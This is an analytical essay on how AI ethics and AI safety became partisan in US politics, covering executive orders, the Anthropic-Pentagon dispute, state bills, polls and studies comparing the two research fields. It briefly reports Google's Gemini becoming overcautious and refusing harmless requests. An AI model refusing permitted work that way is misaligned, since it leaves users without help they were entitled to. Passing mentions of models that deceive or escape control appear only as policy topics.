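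Hagendorff also cites research that links left-wing governments to better health and lower inequality, and left-leaning people to open-mindedness and reflective thinking. Even if these correlations hold, they concern governments and people, so they cannot establish that a rule against causing harm is partisan.

Some of the article's concessions weaken its argument further. Hagendorff accepts that many studies of political bias in language models use poor methods, that developers can approximate neutrality, and that they could have included conservative values but did not. These concessions leave a more modest claim, that current alignment practice favours liberal values. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of alignment researchers' politics, because other people also decide how a model behaves.

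Companies may end up testing the stronger claim, that the lean is inevitable. Meta has said it wants to remove the left-leaning bias from its Llama models, and xAI markets Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. The claim would be false if a company produced a model that was near the political centre and still as truthful and as careful about harm as its rivals.

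## How did AI ethics and AI safety acquire partisan labels in the United States?

Americans came to see AI ethics as belonging to one political party earlier and more completely than they did AI safety. Republicans associated AI ethics with diversity programmes and censorship, and in 2025 Donald Trump made that view federal policy. AI safety was harder to assign to a party, because some of its keenest supporters in Congress were Republicans and many of its critics on the left thought it served technology companies. Conservatives came to call it left-wing largely because of its donors, its links to effective altruism and, in 2026, Trump's quarrel with Anthropic.

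### One order for two communities

In the autumn of 2023, Democrats and Republicans in Congress were still working together on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into regulation with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed licences for developers of advanced models.

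President Joe Biden acted on AI before Congress did, issuing *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its eight principles included safety and security, listed first, and equity and civil rights, listed fourth. The order covered models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. It also warned of discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and supported collective bargaining over AI at work. Its definition of red-teaming (deliberately searching a system for flaws) included both discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.

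The order gave both civil rights groups and safety researchers something they wanted. But it also tied their causes together politically, because the simplest way for a Republican president to remove the equity provisions was to repeal the whole order, including the tests for dangerous models.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that the 110-page order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum in Congress. The order did give Republicans a Biden policy to attack, but cooperation continued. In 2024 Young and another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, co-sponsored a bill to give the government's new AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Trump's own complaint was more about speech than about Biden bypassing Congress. When he first promised to repeal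 the order, at a rally in late 2023, he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to Defense One (2024).

AI safety attracted a different accusation that October. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow had come to Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the critics' fear that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology firms now. On this account, AI safety was a front for Silicon Valley, a complaint one would expect from the left.

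Conservative outlets interpreted the same facts differently. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as backed by a "left-wing billionaire", presumably Dustin Moskovitz, who funds it with his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later traced $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy to the Horizon Institute, which places the fellows. But the fellows are poor evidence of a partisan project. Of the four senators Lazzaro names as having a fellow, two were Republicans and two Democrats. The Washington Examiner also notes that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree about restricting exports of AI chips to China.

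### Gemini and "woke AI"

Conservatives were complaining about "woke" chatbots before Biden's order. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, Elon Musk wrote that training AI to be woke meant training it to lie, which he called deadly. Others posted examples of ChatGPT writing a poem praising Biden but refusing to write one about Trump. Musk was also one of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity, so the complaint did not originally come from people who dismissed AI safety.

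The complaint reached a much wider public in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew America's Founding Fathers as Black and Native American men, and German soldiers of 1943 as people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and apologised. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

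Google had been trying to fix a real problem, which was that image generators stereotype people. A few months earlier, the news site Rest of World had used another image generator, Midjourney, to make 3,000 pictures of people, houses, streets and food from different countries. Lazzaro reports that Midjourney nearly always drew "an Indian person" as an old man with a beard. AI ethics researchers had documented such stereotypes for years, so it was natural to blame them when Google overcorrected.

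Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her in 2021, replied that Google had failed to follow the field's advice. She argued that developers should work out in advance how people will use a system. They would then see that a request for a historical scene differs from a request for a picture of a doctor. This is a good defence of the research, but it could do little for the field's reputation. Most people who saw the pictures had never heard of FAccT, and the pictures seemed to confirm that concern about bias led companies to falsify history.

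### A California bill that split Democrats

The main fight over AI safety in 2024 took place within the Democratic Party. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, so at most one Republican voted against it.

Opposition to the bill then grew in Silicon Valley and among the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. Lofgren's objection drew on the older dispute between the two research communities. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical threats to human existence and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed it in September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks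 of their uses.

Party alone did not predict a politician's position on SB 1047. Opponents argued that the bill would harm start-ups, open research and California's economy, and few called it left-wing. Some opponents were nevertheless moving to the right. Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* had attacked the ideas of both AI safety and AI ethics, endorsed Trump in July 2024.

In July 2024 the Republican Party pledged in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It called the order dangerous and said that it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In its place the party promised AI based on "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform does not specify which ideas were radical, but its references to speech, and its attacks elsewhere on "woke" government, suggest the order's equity provisions. It does not mention loss of control or biological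 weapons. The party thus labelled AI ethics as left-wing by implication, and the order it pledged to repeal also covered AI safety.

### Repeal and renaming

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked items, alongside orders on Covid vaccination and West Bank sanctions. The opening section condemns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) said American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise anything that stood in the way of American dominance.

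Vice President JD Vance was the first senior figure in the administration to reject AI safety by name. At a summit in Paris that February, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that large companies may ask for safety rules for their own benefit. His objection was therefore economic, and he treated ideological bias as a separate problem.

Both communities lost official favour in March, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, sent outside partners a new research agreement. In it, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In the previous agreement, NIST had encouraged them to look for models that discriminated by gender,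 race, age or economic status. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against ideological bias was reaching government scientists, whose agency had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia", according to Biometric Update. He has long ridiculed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, so the objections did not come only from safety researchers defending their own field.

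Institutions also changed their names. Britain was first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and explicitly dropping societal issues such as bias and disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Britain's Labour government is centre-left, so moving away from bias research does not by itself show that a government is conservative. Labour ministers wanted good relations with Trump, but they also wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security. The institute continued to study whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

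In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept much of the institute's work and would still arrange tests with AI companies, including tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by a group that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission as evidence of bipartisan support.

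In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, and renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the new name as part of the same shift. NIST linked the change to Trump's January 2025 order and to closer partnership with industry.

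The administration treated AI safety and AI ethics differently in practice. Officials who disliked the word "safety" could keep the tests and call them security, but they had no similar substitute name for research on unequal treatment by race and sex. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and gave DEI and misinformation as examples. Projects on biased algorithms were vulnerable because they often used the same vocabulary as DEI programs. Senator Ted Cruz had already published a list of more than 3,400 grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. ProPublica found that the list included scientific projects that had merely used words such as "diversify" or mentioned women and minorities among the people who would benefit.

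### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump published an AI strategy and signed three orders, one of which made the complaint that AI ethics is "woke" part of federal policy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a phrase that safety researchers use about human extinction.

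The order defines DEI in AI as suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, and building in concepts including unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality, which are common in AI ethics scholarship. It gives three examples. In the first, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order doesn't name the model, but it is plainly Gemini. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model's output said that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

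An AI ethics researcher could accept part of this complaint. A system that serves one race and refuses another fails almost any test of equal treatment, and AI ethics researchers developed many of those tests. The disagreement is about the third part of the definition, which counts building the concept of systemic racism into a model as ideology, however good the evidence for it. Systemic racism is a claim about how institutions work, and scholars offer evidence for it. The definition therefore conflicts with the order's requirement that models prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, at least where the evidence supports the claim.

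The order's legal effect is much narrower than its language. It covers only large language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors must make models truthful and ideologically neutral, but they can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results. National security systems can get exceptions. In the same document, Trump said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company that ignored the order could lose its contracts and have to pay to replace its system, but it would not break the law.

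The strategy went further, instructing NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Brookings compared this to top-down censorship. But the strategy also called for research on how models work internally and how to control them, and for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, both of which safety researchers had wanted for years. The administration thus rejected AI ethics but adopted some of AI safety's programme.

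Later that year, Trump administration officials also grew more hostile to AI safety. In October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after one of its co-founders published an essay about being afraid of what the company was building. Vance had suggested much the same about large companies in general, but Sacks directed the charge at a company whose founders came from the AI safety community. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also covered safety laws, but it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force models to give false answers.

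### Trump against Anthropic

The strongest attack on AI safety as a left-wing cause came from a dispute over weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the only company whose model ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked it not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose their targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms.

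Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post that Fox News reproduced, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its leaders "leftwing nut jobs". About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. He accused the company of corporate virtue-signalling and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. GSA, which manages federal purchasing, removed Anthropic from its list of suppliers and said it rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work.

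The grounds for calling Anthropic "woke" were weak. Trump's 2025 order used the word to mean altering facts or representation for the sake of diversity, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and weapons. Many libertarians and conservatives also oppose mass surveillance of citizens. Anthropic said its limit on weapons was partly technical, because Claude still made mistakes that could be lethal if nobody checked its decisions. The Pentagon had a stronger argument, which did not concern wokeness either. It said that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights, and that it had offered to acknowledge existing surveillance laws in writing. Anthropic replied that other clauses would have let the government set those safeguards aside.

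OpenAI's conduct supports the same conclusion. Within hours it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that its wording was as strong. If the limits themselves had been too radical, the Pentagon should have objected to them in OpenAI's contract too. Anthropic's refusal to accept the government's wording, its executives' public criticism and its reputation as a Democratic company probably mattered more. Soon afterwards, Breitbart reported on $200 million in donations by people connected with the company.

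Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Trump and Hegseth of bullying and asked whether politics was driving national security decisions. The dispute gave Democrats a reason to defend an AI safety company regardless of its other views.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law. These early rulings left Anthropic free to deal with much of the government but still excluded from Pentagon contracts.

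### Testing without the word "safety"

Within four months of attacking Anthropic for its safeguards, the administration set up a system for examining advanced models before release. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. Trump said he did not intend to license AI. However, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

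The request to OpenAI, whose president is a major donor to Trump's super PAC, suggests that officials acted against Anthropic partly because they were worried about the models, and not only because of the February quarrel. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences in 2023, which accelerationists had regarded as the worst idea in AI policy. A Republican administration was now close to running a licensing system itself, with less public explanation than a law would have required. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

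### "Regulatory capture"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Republican leaders refused to help. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used two Sunday television interviews to oppose a moratorium, warn about China and say that companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks told Amodei to slow down if he wanted to, and to stop pretending he needed anyone's permission.

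This reply is partly reasonable, since no law forces a company to build a more powerful model. But it does not address the reason for asking, which is that only a government can remove two obstacles to holding back. A less careful competitor may overtake a laboratory that pauses alone, and an agreement among competitors to pause could break antitrust law.

Sacks also questioned the campaigners' motives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated". Coxon's resignation had started the new push for AI reform. In November Amodei set out a fuller plan, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Sacks called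 it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

Critics on both the left and the right make this charge. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) argues that big business doesn't need to capture the proposed rules because it created them. Five days earlier, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Politico's sources made a similar complaint about the fellows in 2023. Left-wing critics usually conclude that someone other than the companies should write strict rules, while Sacks concludes that there should be few rules.

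Whether Amodei's plan is regulatory capture depends on who would bear the costs. Outside testing and compulsory delays would fall mainly on the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and hardly affect start-ups that build on existing models, which counts against the charge. But companies already at the frontier can afford inspectors more easily than companies trying to reach it, so the rules could still protect the leaders from new rivals. Whether a rule would reduce the danger is also a separate question from why people proposed it.

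By December 2026, support for binding federal rules in Congress was mostly Democratic. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, are both Democrats. The third, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer. None of the three had become law. A Republican in Congress who favoured such rules would have had to oppose the president shortly before an election, so the number of Republican sponsors may understate Republican interest.

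### Republicans who want strict rules

Republicans have fought one another over AI since 2025. That spring, Cruz and the party's leaders tried to put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of Trump's most prominent supporters at the time, said she had voted for the House version without noticing the ban and would have opposed it. Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children, musicians and conservatives unprotected. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

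Some of the 99 senators were voting to end an argument they couldn't win, so the margin exaggerates the strength of feeling. The populists' proposals are better evidence of how strongly they feel. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse. In substance this is an AI safety bill, and it is stricter than California's SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

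In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

These Republicans reach such conclusions because they distrust large technology companies, which they accuse of censoring conservatives and harming children, and because they fear that workers will lose their jobs. Religious conservatives add that no company should try to build a successor to human beings. Few in this wing of the party sympathize with effective altruism, and many would join Trump in condemning "woke AI". Accelerationists in the party care more about economic growth and competition with China.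 The two wings agree about AI ethics, or at least about the caricature of it, but disagree about AI safety. This is probably the main reason the partisan label is less firmly attached to safety.

### What voters think

Voters are less divided over AI than their politicians. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A few years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken in late September 2026 during the argument over Amodei's call for a slowdown. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

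That 22-point gap is far too large to be chance. It may mean that voters were starting to follow their leaders, since Trump and Johnson had rejected a slowdown two weeks before. But Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, and someone can worry about AI in daily life without having a view on how fast it should be developed. The two polls can't show a trend until a pollster repeats one of the questions.

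Party differences also depend on which part of AI policy a pollster asks about. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults supported each of the first two. The parties disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Human control is the central concern of AI safety, so on this evidence the field's main aim had not become partisan among voters. The 2026 Axios Harris poll did find a partisan split over AI companies, but this could easily arise without any disagreement about the technology after a president called one of the companies "radical left".

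Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. The difference between the two parties was well within the margin of error.

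## Has partisan conflict driven safety and ethics researchers further apart?

Partisan conflict has probably not driven AI safety and AI ethics researchers much further apart, judging from what they publish. The two groups were quarrelling in public before most of the partisan labels existed, and the few figures that compare earlier and later years show no clear change. Partisan conflict has more visibly affected how some safety advocates talk to Republicans.

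There was good reason to expect partisan conflict to widen the divide. Once Republicans associated AI ethics with diversity programmes, anyone who wanted Republican votes for AI safety had a motive to keep away from AI ethics, and ethics scholars had a motive to resent that. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warned of something similar. They drew on conflict research about "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions on separate questions come to follow group membership. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer people whom both sides will believe. In a version dated September 2024, they judged that the divide was not entirely partisan, since both left and right included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who did not.

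If party politics has taken over since then, safety and ethics researchers should be writing fewer papers together, attacking each other more in print, or disowning each other's causes to win political favour. The change should also have come after the labels, so the best-known quarrel between the two fields, which came before them, doesn't count as evidence.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked whether society should develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

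The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. The four researchers objected to the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they supported some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals.

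The dispute was partly about forecasts. The letter's signatories thought machines able to compete with human intelligence might arrive soon, while the four considered such machines imaginary. AI's rapid improvement since then has weakened that objection, but it hasn't settled whether people will lose control of AI.

Other parts were political. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's harms on the people and corporations deploying automated systems, and calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In a passage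 quoted by Axbom (2023), the four also object to the institute's philosophy, calling the institute a longtermist organisation aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people.

Bristow and colleagues regard the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences, because so many other disputes depend on it, including how urgent the problem is and whether the people worrying about it are sincere. If everyone agreed that there was, say, a 20% chance of losing control within twenty years, few would call work on it a distraction. They also say that safety research mostly reflects utilitarian values and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which work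 to fund or how far to trust AI companies.

The two sides were closer on corporate power than their tone suggests, since the letter's signatories also wanted to take decisions away from technology executives. The dispute also didn't follow party lines. It began seven months before Biden's executive order and almost a year before the row over Gemini's images, so the partisan labels applied later can't have caused it. In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had already tried to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns about AI.

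### Do they work together less?

Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed picture of who works with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and they also report 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The three figures are consistent if the calculation covers only two groups of fairly similar size. In that case, random pairing would keep about 51% of collaborations within one group, so the separation is real but smaller than 83.1% alone suggests.

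Their claim that the links between the fields are unusually fragile is weaker. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety authors with ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the connections. But when they reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the network having a few very well-connected authors, as many scientific networks do. The distance between the two groups is better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

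These results pool data from 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether the gap widened. *Whose Safety?* makes some comparisons over time using language models' classifications of conference papers. The last two rows of this table are calculated from its published counts. "Ethics venues" are FAccT, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and a smaller conference on equity and access.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
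|---|---|---|
| Safety papers that mention harm to people or social groups | 10.6% (2020–22) | 11.3% (2023–25) |
| Ethics papers that appear at ethics venues | 40% (2020–22) | 32% (2023–25) |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers at ethics venues | 2.9% (2020–24) | 5.9% (2025) |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers at other venues | 1.8% (2020–24) | 6.4% (2025) |

The first row doesn't show the fall expected if safety researchers had been abandoning the concerns of AI ethics. However, only 17 of the 160 safety papers from 2020–22 mention such harm, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed. Ethics papers have meanwhile moved towards the general conferences, where nearly all safety papers appear. Ethics venues have not shut safety papers out, as safety's share of their papers doubled, but its share more than tripled elsewhere. This could reflect growing contact, or it could mean that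 ethics venues missed most of the boom in safety research.

The rapid growth of safety research may itself have left ethics scholars feeling crowded out and resentful, whichever party was in power. The conferences published 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics for the first time. The data also end too early for a good test of whether partisan conflict widened the divide. Researchers wrote many of the 2025 papers before Trump returned to office, and most before he signed the order against "woke AI" in July 2025.

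In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The questions were about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments, not about politics. Technical researchers valued such research less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less often than the other groups. Lack of time and money were the main obstacles to doing more research with human participants. The questionnaire did not list political pressure as an obstacle, so the low ranking of other obstacles does not rule it out.

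The respondents agreed more about dangers than the dispute over the pause letter would suggest. Of four possible harms, they rated both biased decisions and human extinction as relatively high risks, with little difference between disciplines. One interviewee said the two fields had different methods but "the mental structure is the same". Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area.

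This sample probably makes relations look too friendly. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, and people who are hostile to the other field have little reason to attend. Even in this sample, a governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another academic thought attempts to bridge the fields had been superficial, though neither complaint was about party politics.

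### Attacks in print

Open hostility is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined its ideas with their own. About 95.4% hardly engaged with it. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them while addressing the disagreements, and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

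Twenty-six of the 32 hostile papers came from AI ethics and six from AI safety. Among papers that mentioned the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers and 0.9% of the safety papers were hostile. Criticising a field's assumptions is a normal way to write an ethics paper, while safety researchers are more likely to do it in forum posts, so the difference doesn't mean that safety researchers are more tolerant. The counts are approximate. When the two researchers first checked a subset of the scores, their agreement was only moderate, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

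Some of the hostile papers called for much the same government action as the friendlier ones. Seven of the 26 hostile papers from AI ethics discussed public oversight with enforceable powers, as did 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to connect the fields. Papers in both groups also described competition between developers as a threat to safety.

The totals combine papers from before and after 2023, so they can't show whether attacks became more common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which they think may be the main causes of open confrontation.

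*Whose Safety?*, a severe attack on AI safety published in November 2026, argues that the field became dominant through political and financial influence and that its neglect of anti-Black racism follows from intellectual roots in eugenics. Of the 2,182 safety papers it counts, only eight mention race and none names Black communities, partly because papers on social bias in language models were normally classified as ethics. The safety papers also don't fit the field's doomsday image, since only 28 dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

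The complaints mostly predate the labels, so they may not show that ethics scholars have grown angrier since. Two of the main examples date from 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton said that digital intelligence surpassing people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. *Whose Safety?* cites the political attacks on diversity programmes as a reason for researchers to keep working on racism, but it doesn't accuse safety researchers of joining those attacks.

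### Courting conservatives

Some safety advocates have disowned part of AI ethics. The clearest example is AE Studio's appeal to Republicans after the 2024 election, *Making a conservative case for alignment*. It calls preventing human extinction conservative in the most basic sense, because doing so preserves what earlier generations built, and contrasts this with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke or regulate away innovation". It also accuses the left of confusing extinction risk with bias and warns that the right might dismiss all safety work as "woke AI".

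In a speech in London in November 2023, Kamala Harris asked whether losing health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the person affected. She was trying to group the concerns of safety and ethics researchers together. AE Studio thought this made people less receptive to the argument about extinction, and preferred Trump's alarm about "super duper AI".

There is a reasonable case for AE Studio's approach. Extinction and discrimination are different problems, and a legislator may care about one without accepting the politics usually associated with the other. AE Studio reports that Republican policymakers became much more interested after it explained how little anyone understands the inner workings of AI models and how easily China might steal them. If advanced AI could kill everyone, safety advocates also need to speak to people who don't share their views on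 race and gender.

But advocates can separate the subjects without ridiculing one of them. An advocate who calls work on bias unserious reinforces the caricature that politicians later used against ethics researchers' grants. Ethics scholars who had long suspected that safety researchers looked down on them would find some support in the essay. It is only one company's essay, though, and nobody has counted how many safety advocates make the same argument.

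The shift in wording from "safety" to "security" is more ambiguous. AE Studio noted in its February 2025 essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that some policymakers and investors associate "safety" with compliance costs, delays, regulatory capture and lost market share. These worries concern business and competition and have little to do with diversity. Advocates who adopted military language may have been distancing themselves from regulation rather than from AI ethics.

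Replacing "safety" with "security" could still widen the gap, because "safety" can easily cover a patient harmed by a biased medical algorithm, while "security" suggests spies, hackers and weapons. Most leading AI companies' safety frameworks already omitted discrimination from the dangers that would make the company act. *Whose Safety?* identifies two exceptions, NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

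Other appeals to the right attack the AI industry rather than AI ethics. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, one speaker argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, and called for a worldwide halt. The speaker wanted to break technology companies' influence in Washington, as do many ethics scholars. But the speaker also compared AI systems to immigrants who take people's jobs and warned that AI tutors would teach children leftist values, so few ethics scholars would want to join such a campaign, even against the same companies.

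### Common opponents

Since 2025 the two fields have also had more reason to cooperate. Republican leaders in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, which threatened both Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the safety bills then before the legislatures of California and New York. The AI Now Institute, a research group best known for criticising corporate power, opposed the ban, as did Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign against catastrophic risks.

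This alliance required little agreement, because both groups could defend the states' right to pass laws while wanting different laws. A national law that protected only one group's priorities might split them again. Still, researchers who saw each other mainly as political enemies would have found even this limited cooperation difficult.

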